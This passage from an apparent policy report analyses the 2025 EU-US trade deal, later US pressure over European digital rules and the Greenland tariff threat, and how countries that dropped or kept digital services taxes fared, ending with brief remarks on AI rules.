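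The main US promise was to cap tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, including the ordinary duty that the US charges nearly all its trading partners. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU-US Joint Statement on Transatlantic Trade* gives examples. The tariff on a machine with an ordinary duty of 4% would rise from 14% to 15%, because the US had already added 10 percentage points that spring. The tariff on a bicycle with an ordinary duty of 11% would fall from 21% to 15%. So some exporters were slightly worse off than before the deal, though far better off than under a 30% tariff. Carmakers gained most, since their tariff would fall from 27.5% to 15%, but only after the Commission had formally proposed the EU's own tariff cuts. The EU would "continue to pay 50%" on steel and aluminium, according to the White House's *The United States and European Union Reach Massive Trade Deal*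 (2025).

In return, the EU intended to abolish its remaining tariffs on American industrial goods, which the Commission expected to save European importers almost €5 billion. The EU also intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028 and at least $40 billion of AI chips, and it expected European companies to invest another $600 billion in the US. The Commission could not guarantee these purchases or investments because it would not be making them itself.

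The EU also made promises about its own laws, mostly non-digital ones. It said it would address American concerns about its deforestation law and add flexibility to its carbon border levy. On the directive that makes large companies check their supply chains for abuses, it committed to efforts that included proposing changes to the rules on civil liability and climate plans. The Commission's questions and answers describe this last promise as an agreement to "exchange views", which is much weaker than the wording of the deal. The Commission had already proposed to simplify the directive for its own reasons, so the promise may have been a small concession. Still, it had made a change to European law part of a deal with a foreign government while insisting that its laws were not up for negotiation.

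### One sentence on digital barriers, read two ways

In point 17 of the joint statement, both sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU's only specific concession there is a promise not to adopt or maintain network usage fees, which telecoms operators would charge companies such as video platforms for the traffic those companies generate. The EU had no such fee, so this was a rare written promise not to introduce a rule. Both sides also agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions.

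The US and the EU took weeks to settle the wording of their trade statement. Bloomberg's *EU-US Trade Statement Held Up Over Digital Laws, FT Says* (2025) cites a mid-August Financial Times report that the digital rules were holding it up. Washington wanted to leave room for concessions on the DSA, but the Commission had called such concessions unacceptable. Trump did not plan to lower the car tariff until the statement was ready. The final text mentions neither the DSA nor the DMA, but it is firmer than the American fact sheet of July, in which the two sides only "intend" to address digital barriers.

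The sentence's scope depends on the word "unjustified". American officials think the sentence covers the DMA and DSA because they consider both laws unjustified. The Commission considers them justified and concludes that the sentence doesn't apply to them. Asked what the deal meant for the two laws, the Commission answered "Nothing", and it gave the same answer for national digital taxes. Neither side could take the other to court over the difference, because the statement is a political text with no legal force.

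At a European Commission briefing, Edith Hancock of Dow Jones asked why officials were confident that the wording would protect them from further pressure and from eventually making concessions on those laws. The spokesperson replied that they were confident they had a good basis, but that confidence lasted less than a week.

### Four rounds of pressure over digital rules

On 25 August 2025, four days after the joint statement, Trump threatened in a post to impose "substantial additional Tariffs" on any country that kept digital taxes, legislation, rules or regulations (Washington Examiner, *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*). He also threatened to restrict exports of American chips, which the EU had just said it would buy. He did not name a country or set a date. He complained that such taxes gave China's largest technology companies "a complete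 pass" (Butler, 2025, Euronews).

The November demand was more specific. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer came to Brussels on 24 November to discuss how the deal was being carried out. In the joint statement, the two sides had intended only to "consider the possibility" of cooperating on steel. Now, in an interview quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025), Lutnick said that if the EU rolled back its technology rules, "we will come up with a cool steel and aluminum deal".

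It is less clear how much Lutnick was asking for. Corlin (2025), in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees to soften digital*, reported that he did not call for the EU to remove the laws, only to apply them in a "more balanced" way. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* also says he urged a "balanced approach". Greer complained about enforcement, which he called "quite aggressive at times". If enforcement was the real target, the EU could have met the demand by opening fewer cases, without passing any law. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, refused the same day. Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reported her saying that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation".

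The next threat targeted services instead of goods. On 5 December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. On 16 December Greer's office accused the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives" against American service companies. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that the office named DHL, SAP, Mistral, Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis, Siemens and Spotify. None of the nine writes or enforces EU law, but several are among the best-known companies in France and Germany, whose governments have a lot of influence in the EU.

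A week later Secretary of State Marco Rubio barred five Europeans from the United States. They were Thierry Breton, the former commissioner; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse (Fortune, 2025). Rubio accused them of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. Bloomberg's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025) reported that Paris and Berlin called the bans unacceptable intimidation. The bans came with no conditions that the five could meet to have them lifted.

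### Do the rules single out American companies?

The American complaint is partly about how many of the companies covered by the DMA are American. The Commission has designated seven gatekeepers under the act: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese company ByteDance, and Booking, whose travel site is based in Amsterdam. On this view, a threshold that covers five American giants and spares nearly every European company has the same effect as a rule that names those five. ITIF wants the EU to correct the DMA's "discriminatory effects", preferably through negotiation, and treats the dispute as one between friends.

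The EU replies that it regulates companies based on their size and conduct, regardless of nationality. Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič made this point to Lutnick and Greer in November. The Deccan Herald's *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech* reports that, after the August threat, a Commission spokesperson pointed to the three most recent enforcement decisions under the DSA, which concerned AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, all Chinese-owned. These decisions counter Trump's claim that China gets a free pass, but they are a weaker answer to the charge of discrimination, because none of them was a fine and the first company to be fined was American.

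Much of the disagreement is about what discrimination means. If it means treating like companies differently, the Americans would need to point to a European or Chinese platform of similar size that the Commission has left alone, and there are very few. If it means putting a heavier burden on one country's companies, then almost any rule for dominant platforms discriminates against the United States, because most of them are American. Washington does not have to choose between these definitions, because Section 301 also covers practices that are merely "unreasonable".

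### Greenland, and a threat withdrawn

The largest threat concerned Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom, rather than technology. On 17 January 2026 Trump announced a 10% tariff on goods from eight European countries that had sent soldiers there. The tariff would start on 1 February, rise to 25% on 1 June, and stay until Denmark agreed to sell the island to the United States. Six of the countries were EU members, and the other two were Norway and the United Kingdom. An extra 10% would have exceeded the 15% ceiling that Trump had promised six months earlier.

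The EU responded more firmly than it had in July. The European Parliament suspended work on approving the trade deal. Governments discussed letting the €93 billion of countermeasures take effect, which the EU had suspended only until early February. President Emmanuel Macron of France called for using the Anti-Coercion Instrument. On 21 January, after meeting NATO's secretary general Mark Rutte in Davos, Trump announced the framework of a future agreement on Greenland and dropped the tariffs.

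Advocates of firmness can point to this as the one time the EU prepared to hit back and the United States gave way. But Trump had more than European retaliation to consider. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, Republicans in Congress opposed the plan, and Rutte had offered talks on Arctic security that allowed Trump to claim a result. And no plausible tariff could have made Denmark agree to sell Greenland, whereas tariffs might well lead the EU to amend a platform law.

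### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

The instrument covers threats as well as measures already in force, so the threat of 16 December 2025 fits it closely. The procedure has four stages:

1. The Commission examines the foreign measure, on its own initiative or at someone's request. It should normally finish within four months.
2. If the Commission finds coercion, it asks the Council, where the national governments vote, to confirm the finding. The Council normally has eight weeks, or ten at most, and needs a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 governments representing 65% of the EU's population.
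3. The Commission calls on the other country to stop and tries to settle the matter through negotiation, mediation or an international tribunal.
4. If that fails, and if countermeasures are necessary and in the EU's interest, the Commission adopts them after putting them to a committee of national officials.

The countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and the suspension of some intellectual property rights. Services matter most here because the United States sells Europe more services than it buys, and a tariff on goods does not cover the services trade, where American technology companies have the most to lose.

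The EU had still never used the instrument when Trump withdrew the Greenland threat. Time was one obstacle. If the Commission had opened an examination on 18 January and everyone had used the full period allowed, the Council would have confirmed the coercion in late July, almost two months after the 25% tariff began. The Commission can work faster than that, but it could hardly have finished within the two weeks Trump had given. The €93 billion list, by contrast, was ready at once because the EU had already adopted it under an older law.

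Winning enough votes to use the instrument was another obstacle. France had long been readier to use it than Italy, for example, and governments that rely on American weapons and on American support for Ukraine had reasons besides trade to avoid escalation. American negotiators could see these obstacles too. But the lack of use does not prove that the instrument failed, because a successful deterrent goes unused. CEPA still counts the instrument's "broad powers" among Europe's levers. The selection problem that hides successful American threats could also hide a successful European one, although the four rounds of pressure over digital rules suggest that the instrument's existence did not deter much.

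### The courts remove the original threat

A month after the Greenland episode, the tariff that had led the EU to negotiate lost its legal basis. Trump had imposed his "reciprocal" tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law, after declaring the trade deficit a national emergency. The Supreme Court ruled against those tariffs on 20 February 2026, by six votes to three (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a president claiming such power must "identify clear congressional authorization to exercise it". The ruling did not affect the tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, which rest on a separate national security law.

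*New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the administration next imposed a temporary 10% worldwide tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. In May the US Court of International Trade ruled, two to one, that this too exceeded the president's authority. In July the administration used Section 301 to impose tariffs of 10% or 12.5% on 60 trading partners over forced labour.

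The EU nevertheless ratified its side of the deal in June 2026, four months after the Supreme Court struck down the tariff that the EU had made concessions to reduce. The EU still benefited from the lower tariff on cars, and it could not rule out new tariffs under other statutes. In a joint statement that July, BusinessEurope and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) welcomed the deal's implementation for its "greater predictability and planning certainty". By then Trump had threatened a 100% tariff over digital services taxes, and that same month he announced the investigation of EU technology fines, after the Commission had fined Google.

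On 25 November 2026 USTR proposed the permanent replacement. EU goods would pay 15%, including the ordinary duty, as the deal provided. The legal ground is excess manufacturing capacity, meaning factories that produce more than the market demands, often with state support. Digital rules are not part of it. The tariff can't take effect until after a public hearing on 25 January 2027. Greer said of the negotiated caps, "We're sticking to that," according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production, retains 15% cap for Korea, Japan* (2026).

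### Did the deal invite the demands?

Most of the demands were older than the deal.

| Date | Pressure | Did the demand predate the deal? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2025 | Tariffs and chip restrictions for countries with digital taxes or rules | Yes | Trump set no date; the EU kept its laws |
| 24 November 2025 | Lower steel tariffs in exchange for looser digital rules | Yes, but not the offer on steel | The EU refused |
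| 16 December 2025 | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | Yes, but not the list of companies | The EU kept its laws |
| 23 December 2025 | Visa bans on five Europeans | The complaint did; the bans carried no demand | The US imposed them |
| 17 January 2026 | Tariffs until Denmark sells Greenland | Yes | Trump withdrew the threat |
| 25 November 2026 | 15% tariff over excess capacity | The EU had already accepted the rate | Hearing due in January 2027 |

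Trump spoke of tariffs on Denmark over Greenland in January 2025, before returning to office, and the White House attacked foreign digital taxes and fines in February, five months before the deal. After the deal, the US shifted its pressure from goods to services and individuals, but its demands were not new. This counts against the simplest version of the reputation argument, in which Washington made new demands because it had seen the EU yield.

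Even if Washington wanted all this anyway, it may have pressed harder or sooner because the July deal convinced it that the EU would rather make concessions than fight. The timing is suggestive, since Lutnick made his offer five days after the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which he thought too timid. But he was in Brussels for a scheduled meeting about the trade deal, and he would presumably have brought up the steel tariffs whatever the Commission had published the week before.

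No similar economy refused a deal, so the countries that Trump threatened offer only a partial comparison with the EU. His August post covered every country with digital rules, whatever it had conceded. The Greenland tariffs targeted governments that had sent soldiers, including Norway, which was not a party to the EU's deal. Canada gave up its digital services tax in June 2025, yet Almazora reports that in summer 2026 it faced a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of its goods. Canada retaliated, and before the November elections Washington eased the tariff for nine categories of product. This evidence fits better with the view that the demands would have come anyway than with the view that earlier concessions invited them, although Canada's case also shows that a concession can give little protection.

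The third reading, that the deal averted something worse, has the strongest numerical support. The EU avoided a 30% tariff in August 2025 and probably a round of retaliation, and it still has its tariff ceiling. Under the November proposal, India would face a 17% tariff with a trade agreement and 25% without one, and Vietnam 20% or 35%. Those gaps overstate what a deal is worth, however, because the US sets both rates. The court ruling also complicates the assessment. From February to July 2026, the temporary tariff was the same for countries with and without deals, so the EU's concessions gained it very little on ordinary goods in those months. Had the EU held out until the ruling, it would have faced a much higher tariff for about half a year. That tariff was unlawful from the start, but nobody in July 2025 could have counted on the ruling.

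The record on assurances is mixed, which the theory does not quite anticipate. Washington has so far proposed no tariff above the one rate it put in writing, and when the courts removed the legal basis for that rate, it rebuilt the tariff at the same level. But it kept making threats about everything else, including some that would have breached the ceiling. The EU had secured a promise about the rate but none about its laws, because the two sides had agreed on a clause that each could read as it liked. Such a clause is probably worse for a regulator than no clause, since it lets the other side present a new threat as a request that the regulator keep an old promise.

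*Τι άλλαξε στην Ευρώπη απέναντι στον Τραμπ;* (Nikitas, 2026), a HuffPost Greece article from 27 November 2026, described Europeans as less willing to retreat before Trump and pointed to plans to tax American technology companies, favour European arms makers and finance Ukraine. Politico's *EU leaders brave clash with Trump over tech tax, defense, Ukraine*, published the same day, reported that diplomats were asking what they had left to lose, an attitude that weak assurances would produce.

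The rival explanation, that Europe became firmer because Trump had become weaker, may be partly right but cannot account for all of Europe's defiance. The Republicans had just lost ground in the midterm elections, which may have made it easier to defy him, and in a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken afterwards, 62% of respondents supported efforts to repeal the tariffs. If Trump's weakness is the reason, Europe's firmness should fade when his position recovers. But the Commission had fined Google in July, well before the vote, and Trump proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners three weeks after it.

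## Digital services taxes: countries that dropped them and countries that kept them

No economy comparable to the EU refused a trade deal in 2025, so it is hard to say what would have happened if one had. Digital services taxes (DSTs) allow a better comparison, because governments facing the same American objection made different choices. Canada, India and New Zealand dropped theirs, while the United Kingdom, France, Italy and Spain kept theirs. The countries that dropped the tax did not get lower American tariff rates than those that kept it, and Canada was refusing further demands over its digital rules 14 months after dropping its DST. But most of those tariffs had little to do with DSTs, which limits what the comparison can show.

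### How the tax works and why Washington objects

A company pays a digital services tax (DST) on its revenue in the country where its users are, whereas it pays ordinary corporate tax on its profit, mainly where it has offices and staff. Governments introduced DSTs because companies such as Google and Meta sell a lot of advertising in countries where they report little profit.

Canada's digital services tax applied to groups with at least €750 million in worldwide revenue and C$20 million in Canadian digital revenue, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Digital revenue meant revenue from online marketplaces, online advertising, social media and user data. A hypothetical company above the worldwide threshold with C$220 million in Canadian digital revenue would owe 3% of C$200 million, or C$6 million, because the first C$20 million was exempt. At a profit margin of 10%, the tax would take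 27% of the company's C$22 million Canadian profit before any corporate tax. At a margin of 3%, it would take 91%. If the company made a loss, it would still owe C$6 million. A Canadian rival with the same sales in Canada but worldwide revenue of €700 million would owe nothing.

The American complaint centers on the exemption for that smaller rival. *Digital Services Tax* (Peters, 2026) presents the complaint for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. The CCIA considers such taxes neutral in wording but discriminatory in practice, because the thresholds mostly catch American companies. It also argues that European sellers, app developers and advertisers end up paying the taxes. Both points may be partly right, but each weakens the other. If Google adds the tax to the price of a florist's advertisements, the florist pays it,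 and Google loses only the sales that the higher price prevents.

The objection to taxing revenue is stronger and applies regardless of a company's nationality, as the example of the company with the 3% margin shows. Canada made this problem worse by backdating its tax, so that the first payment covered three years. If its sales had been the same each year, the hypothetical company would have owed C$18 million at once.

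### The French tax and the 2021 truce

France enacted its tax in July 2019. The 3% tax applies to companies with more than €750 million in digital revenue worldwide and €25 million in France. The first Trump administration had already opened a Section 301 investigation, and in December it found that the tax discriminated against American companies. Its investigators noted that French officials called it a "GAFA tax", after Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. The administration proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, cheese and handbags.

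France paused its digital services tax without repealing it. In January 2020 Macron and Trump agreed to wait for international tax talks, and France delayed collection until December, when it sent out the bills. The US announced a 25% tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods but suspended it in January 2021, just as it was due to take effect. France's concession lasted less than a year, and no US tariff over the tax took effect in those years.

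By then USTR had investigated nearly a dozen jurisdictions, and in 2021 it prepared tariffs against Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK as well. That autumn the two sides reached a truce through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that hosts negotiations on international tax. The countries with DSTs promised to withdraw them once a new system was in place, and the US dropped its tariffs in return. Under the new system, a country could tax part of a very large company's profit if the company had customers there, even without an office.

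The new system never began because it needed a treaty that could not take effect without the United States. Negotiators published a text in 2023, but governments never signed it, and in January 2025 Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the US. The Americans can now accuse the Europeans of breaking the truce by keeping taxes they had promised to withdraw, and the Europeans can reply that Washington broke it by abandoning the treaty on which that promise depended. In February 2025 the White House told USTR to consider reopening the cases against Austria, France, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK, and to look at Canada's tax.

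### What Canada gave up

Canada announced its digital services tax in 2020, saying it would prefer an international solution, and passed it in 2024. In *Canadian Government Caves on Digital Services Tax*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist blames the government for much of what followed. He writes that Canada alone refused to extend a moratorium on new digital services taxes, and that it dismissed years of warnings from American politicians of both parties. On 19 June 2025 the finance minister was still saying the tax was "going ahead". Trump suspended trade talks on 27 June, and the US Treasury secretary said a Section 301 investigation would follow. Canada cancelled the tax on 29 June.

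American companies avoided a bill of about US$2 billion, most of it for past years, when Canada rescinded its digital services tax, according to Gillies (2025), in *U.S. trade talks resume after Canada rescinds tech tax*. Canada gave up an expected C$7.2 billion over five years to restart trade talks with the United States. Daniel Béland, a political scientist at McGill University, called the decision a "clear victory" for the White House and big technology companies, and thought it made Prime Minister Mark Carney look vulnerable to Trump's outbursts.

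Dropping the tax was a reasonable bet if it gave Canada even a modest chance of avoiding a broad tariff increase, even if the United States went on to make further demands. The C$7.2 billion expected from the tax over five years is about US$1 billion a year. The United States imported roughly $410 billion of Canadian goods in 2024, so an extra tariff of a quarter of a percentage point on all of them would have raised about as much, though American importers would have borne part of it.

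Geist mainly objects to the timing, arguing that Canada could have delayed the first payment and traded the tax away as part of a wider deal. Instead, the government insisted on collecting it and then cancelled it just to restart negotiations, so it could no longer trade the tax for anything in them. He also says the government habitually talks tough to technology companies and then looks for a way out. His examples include a law requiring platforms to pay for news, which led Meta to block news links in Canada, and an AI bill that the government decided not to reintroduce. If he is right, Washington already had reason to expect Canada to yield when Trump made his threat.

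### What Canada got afterwards

Canada and the US had hoped for a deal by 21 July 2025 but did not reach one. On 1 August the US raised its tariff on Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, citing fentanyl smuggling and Canada's retaliation against earlier tariffs. Most Canadian exports were exempt from the increase under the North American trade agreement. Mexico had made no comparable concession on digital taxes that summer, and the US kept its tariff on Mexican goods at 25% for another 90 days. In October Trump broke off talks with Canada again, this time over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario that used an old Ronald Reagan speech against tariffs.

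The tax remained law until Parliament repealed it in a budget approved on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget* (2026). The US Supreme Court had struck down the 35% tariff five weeks earlier. Canada completed the repeal even though it could have threatened to collect the tax after all.

Canada made new digital concessions that spring, according to *They Already Had Almost Everything* (Appleton, 2026). On 21 May the Canadian broadcasting regulator told large foreign streaming services to contribute 15% of their Canadian revenue to Canadian content. Thirteen days later the government directed the regulator to reverse the decision and offered about $600 million a year in public money instead. In July the government confirmed that it would also scrap an older 5% contribution, which foreign services had never paid because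 the courts had suspended it.

A trade deal seemed close in August, and Greer announced that it would include "digital trade alignment". Canada's chief negotiator, Janice Charette, said the Americans asked until the last session for Canada to remove a rule requiring streaming platforms to give Canadian programmes prominence. She said they also wanted some say over Canada's future trade agreements, though she could not tell whether they meant consultation, approval or a veto. Canada refused. *Canada pulls out of trade talks at last moment* (Osman, 2026) reports that Carney suspended the talks 20 minutes before a midnight deadline on 21 August. A 50% tariff on about US$20 billion of Canadian goods then took effect. Carney complained of last-minute changes that "called into question the reliability of any deal", while Greer blamed "new demands and walkbacks" by Canada.

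Canada's case is the closest match in the record to what critics of yielding predict. Canada gave up the tax and then the streaming payments, and Washington then asked it to give up the prominence rule too. But the American complaint about streaming payments was years old, and Appleton himself thinks that steel, aluminium, cars and lumber made up the larger part of the negotiation. He also accepts the Canadian ambassador's view that no single issue caused the deal to fail. It is safer to conclude only that giving up the tax did not satisfy Washington, because the evidence here does not prove that the concession led Washington to demand more.

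Canada's refusal in August offers a second test. Canada retaliated and stayed away from formal talks. On 3 November Carney said of the Americans, "They're asking less and they're offering more," according to Karadeglija (2026), in *More intense U.S. trade negotiations have started, Carney says*. Carney had good reason to say this because he had just walked out of talks, and Americans were voting in midterm elections that day, after months of tariffs. Still, Washington had already eased part of the tariff, and later that month it left Canada off the list of economies facing new tariffs over excess manufacturing capacity. Caruso-Moro (2026), in *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative*, reported Greer's view that steel, aluminium and cars were still holding up a deal.

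Canada's negotiators urged the government to take a deal soon rather than risk the economic pain of waiting out Trump's last two years, Kapelos, Ha and Walsh reported in *Canadian negotiators dispel idea Canada can just play for time* (2026).

### Six other countries and the EU tariff

India dropped its digital taxes in two steps. It ended a 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024, before Trump returned to office, after companies complained that its scope was unclear. It then ended a 6% levy on online advertising from 1 April 2025, which looks like a gesture to Washington. The next day Trump announced a 26% tariff on Indian goods. He had calculated the rate from the trade deficit, so the levy could hardly have changed it. By late August the tariff was 50%, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil. A deal in February 2026 lowered it to 18%.

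New Zealand withdrew a draft digital services tax in May 2025, having never collected one. The US tariff on New Zealand's goods rose from 10% to 15% that August, apparently because the country sold the US slightly more than it bought.

The United Kingdom kept its 2% tax when it reached a trade deal with Trump in May 2025. The deal left most British goods at a 10% tariff and let in a quota of British cars at the same rate. Geist presents this as an outcome Canada could have had. In December 2025, however, the US suspended a separate technology agreement with Britain, and press reports listed the tax among the US grievances.

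France, Italy and Spain each kept a 3% tax. Italy came closest to a concession in April 2025, when Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni agreed with Trump on the need for "non-discriminatory" digital taxation, but it did not repeal the tax.

| Country | Choice | American threat over the tax | The next 12 to 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cancelled in June 2025, repealed in March 2026 | No trade talks, and a new tariff within a week | Talks resumed; 35% tariff on non-exempt goods from August 2025; 50% on US$20 billion of goods from August 2026 |
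| India | Ended its two levies in August 2024 and April 2025 | Section 301 tariffs, prepared and dropped in 2021 | 50% tariff by August 2025, cut to 18% in February 2026 |
| New Zealand | Withdrew a draft in May 2025 | Only the general threat to countries with such taxes | Tariff raised from 10% to 15% |
| United Kingdom | Kept 2% | Renewed Section 301 case | 10% tariff on most goods; technology agreement suspended |
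| France | Kept 3% | Renewed Section 301 case; 100% tariff on wine in June 2026 | The EU's 15% tariff ceiling |
| Italy and Spain | Kept 3% | Renewed Section 301 cases | The EU's 15% tariff ceiling |

In the summer of 2025, the countries that had dropped their digital services taxes (DSTs) faced headline US tariffs of 15% to 50%, and those that had kept them faced 10% or 15%. This is evidence against the idea that dropping a DST earns a country a lower tariff, but it doesn't show that keeping one does. India's rate reflected its purchases of Russian oil, and New Zealand's reflected its small trade surplus with the US. Britain got 10% largely because the US does not run a goods deficit with it. Canada's headline rate was 35%, but its average tariff was far lower because of the exemption.

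The EU provides a cleaner comparison because its members share one trade policy. Germany and Ireland have no DST and got the same 15% tariff ceiling as France, so the deal did not visibly penalize France for its tax or reward Germany for not having one. The shared tariff also protected France, Italy and Spain from the kind of pressure Canada faced alone, since the US could not easily raise the general rate for one of them. It could still target a product that mostly comes from one country, which is presumably why Trump threatened French wine.

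### Writing the ban into trade agreements

The US has since sought more lasting promises. In agreements signed on the same day in October 2025, Malaysia and Cambodia committed not to impose DSTs, or similar taxes, that discriminate against American companies in law or in fact. Appleton writes that the US has been "quietly collecting" terms from twenty countries. He accepts that most of the money and jobs depend on trade in goods, but he examines these terms because "the rules outlast the tariffs". The clauses bind later governments until they renegotiate or leave the agreement, while a president can lift a tariff with one signature.

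The most important words in the promise are "in fact", because they mean that a tax that names no country can still break it if most of the companies that pay are American. The EU rejects this definition of discrimination. In theory, Malaysia could still tax digital revenue without high thresholds, but the tax would also fall on its own small companies. The two countries gave up little at the time, since neither had a DST like France's.

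Malaysia also agreed to consult the US before entering a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. This resembles the demand that puzzled the Canadians in August 2026 and suggests that the US was asking Canada for something it had already obtained elsewhere.

These clauses affect the spread of rules more directly than any loss of European prestige could. A government that has agreed to one cannot freely copy a European digital tax, even if it wants to. If few countries in South-East Asia adopt DSTs over the next decade, the reason may be a treaty obligation to the United States, so their absence would not show that Europe had lost influence.

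### A threat the day after ratification

In June 2026 the EU gave final approval to the trade deal it had struck with the US the previous summer. A day later Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposed a DST on American companies, as Stan reported in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (2026). Trump wrote that the tariff would "supersede Trade Deals", "whether implemented, signed, or not". The EU's deal did not cover digital taxes, according to ABC News' *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports* (2026), so the threat broke no US promise about them. But the deal did promise a 15% ceiling on tariffs, and Trump was now making that ceiling depend on a condition the EU had never accepted. The Commission said it would respond "swiftly and decisively".

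It was unclear which countries Trump meant. About half of the European members of the OECD have proposed, announced or adopted a DST, according to a Tax Foundation count cited in CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax* (2026). The post complained of European governments close to introducing a tax, and Law360 read it as a threat against new taxes only. On that reading, France would be safer than a country still drafting its tax, and other governments would have reason to legislate before Washington objected. But the separate threat against French wine concerned a tax that France had been collecting for years.

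It was also unclear how Trump could impose such a tariff "immediately". In February, the Supreme Court had ruled out tariffs under the emergency-powers law. Section 338 of the Tariff Act of 1930, which he used against Canada in August, allows duties of up to 50%. Section 301 has no such limit but requires an investigation, which the findings from his first term might shorten. European governments had good reason to expect some retaliation, but an immediate 100% tariff was less likely.

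### The EU levy comes back

The EU has repeatedly shelved its own digital tax. The Commission proposed a 3% tax in 2018, but Ireland and several Nordic countries blocked it. In July 2021 the Commission put a new version on hold while the OECD talks continued, as the US had asked. In July 2025, about two weeks before the trade deal, Politico reported that the Commission had dropped a digital levy from its plans for the 2028–2034 budget, and described this as a victory for Trump. The Commission instead proposed a charge on large companies in all industries. Dropping the levy was probably a concession to the US, but this is unproven because the Commission never publicly gave American pressure as the reason.

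On 21 November 2026 the levy returned in a draft budget from António Costa, president of the European Council, the body of EU national leaders. Companies with more than €750 million in worldwide turnover and at least €50 million in digital turnover in the EU would pay 3% of their turnover from online advertising, digital marketplaces and user data. Unlike Canada's tax, the levy appears not to exempt an initial amount of turnover, so a company's bill would jump from nothing to €1.5 million when its digital turnover reached €50 million.

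The Commission expects the levy to raise about €5.9 billion a year, as Stanciuc reported in *CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services tax* (2026). The money would go straight into the EU budget. The levy would be added to the national taxes, so a company covered by both would pay about 6% on its French advertising revenue.

Costa said that the tax was "in no way directed against any particular company or country", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU proposes tax on Big Tech, 200 billion euro cuts*. After the leaders met on 26 November, von der Leyen said that it had "broad support", according to The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026). The CCIA opposes the tax and warned that it could fuel trade tensions. Sweden's Europe minister was sceptical of new taxes in general, saying "It's money taken from somewhere else", according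 to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026). The loudest complaints about Costa's draft concerned the budget's size, which Germany's chancellor thought too big, and support for farmers, which Macron's office was unhappy about.

The levy is still a long way from becoming law. New EU revenue needs the agreement of all 27 governments and then ratification in each country, so the US could block the levy by persuading just one of them. Leaders were also far from agreeing on the budget as a whole, according to the headline of The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026). EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026) gives 2027 as the target for talks on the directive. Trump's June threat applies to a country that imposes a tax, so the draft alone does not trigger it.

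Even so, the revival suggests that concessions are not always permanent. Sixteen months after the apparent retreat, and five months after the threat of a 100% tariff, the levy was back with nearly the same rate and thresholds as in 2018. Canada's tax has not come back, although the leader of the Bloc Québécois called for its return after the talks collapsed in August, as Collins reported in *Culture change* (2026). The form of each concession may explain the difference. The EU had only declined to propose the levy, whereas Canada would have to pass a new law in the middle of a trade negotiation.

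The levy was revived mainly to raise money. The EU has to finance a budget of about €1.5 trillion while its richer members demand lower contributions, and the levy would bring in some €41 billion over seven years. It also let Costa drop the charge on all large companies, which European businesses had opposed. Leaders could support the levy while fearing American tariffs as much as before, as long as they thought the money was worth the risk of retaliation.

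A revival would also weaken the EU's position in future negotiations. If the US government concludes that European concessions last only until the next budget, it will offer less in return for them and have more reason to insist on a written ban like Malaysia's, which would be much harder to undo than the quiet omission of 2025.

### A tax is an imperfect stand-in for an AI rule

Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of yielding from the effects of other differences between them. The most obvious difference is how much they depend on the American market. Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States in 2024, and Britain sent roughly a sixth. A country as dependent as Canada is more likely both to yield and to face further demands, so yielding and further demands could be correlated even if neither caused the other.

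Digital services taxes (DSTs) also differ from safety rules in that a company can pay one in France without changing anything it sells in Brazil. Companies don't need to build a worldwide version of a product to comply, so these cases are not evidence about whether companies stop following a regulator's rules abroad after it retreats. They are evidence only about bargaining and what other governments copy.

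An AI rule that a government postpones under pressure may also be harder to bring back than the EU's digital levy. A tax raises money every year, which gives finance ministers a lasting reason to revive it. A rule that requires companies to test hiring systems for bias raises no revenue, and most of the people it protects will never know that it helped them.

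## Data protection: how the GDPR spread while its enforcement was criticised

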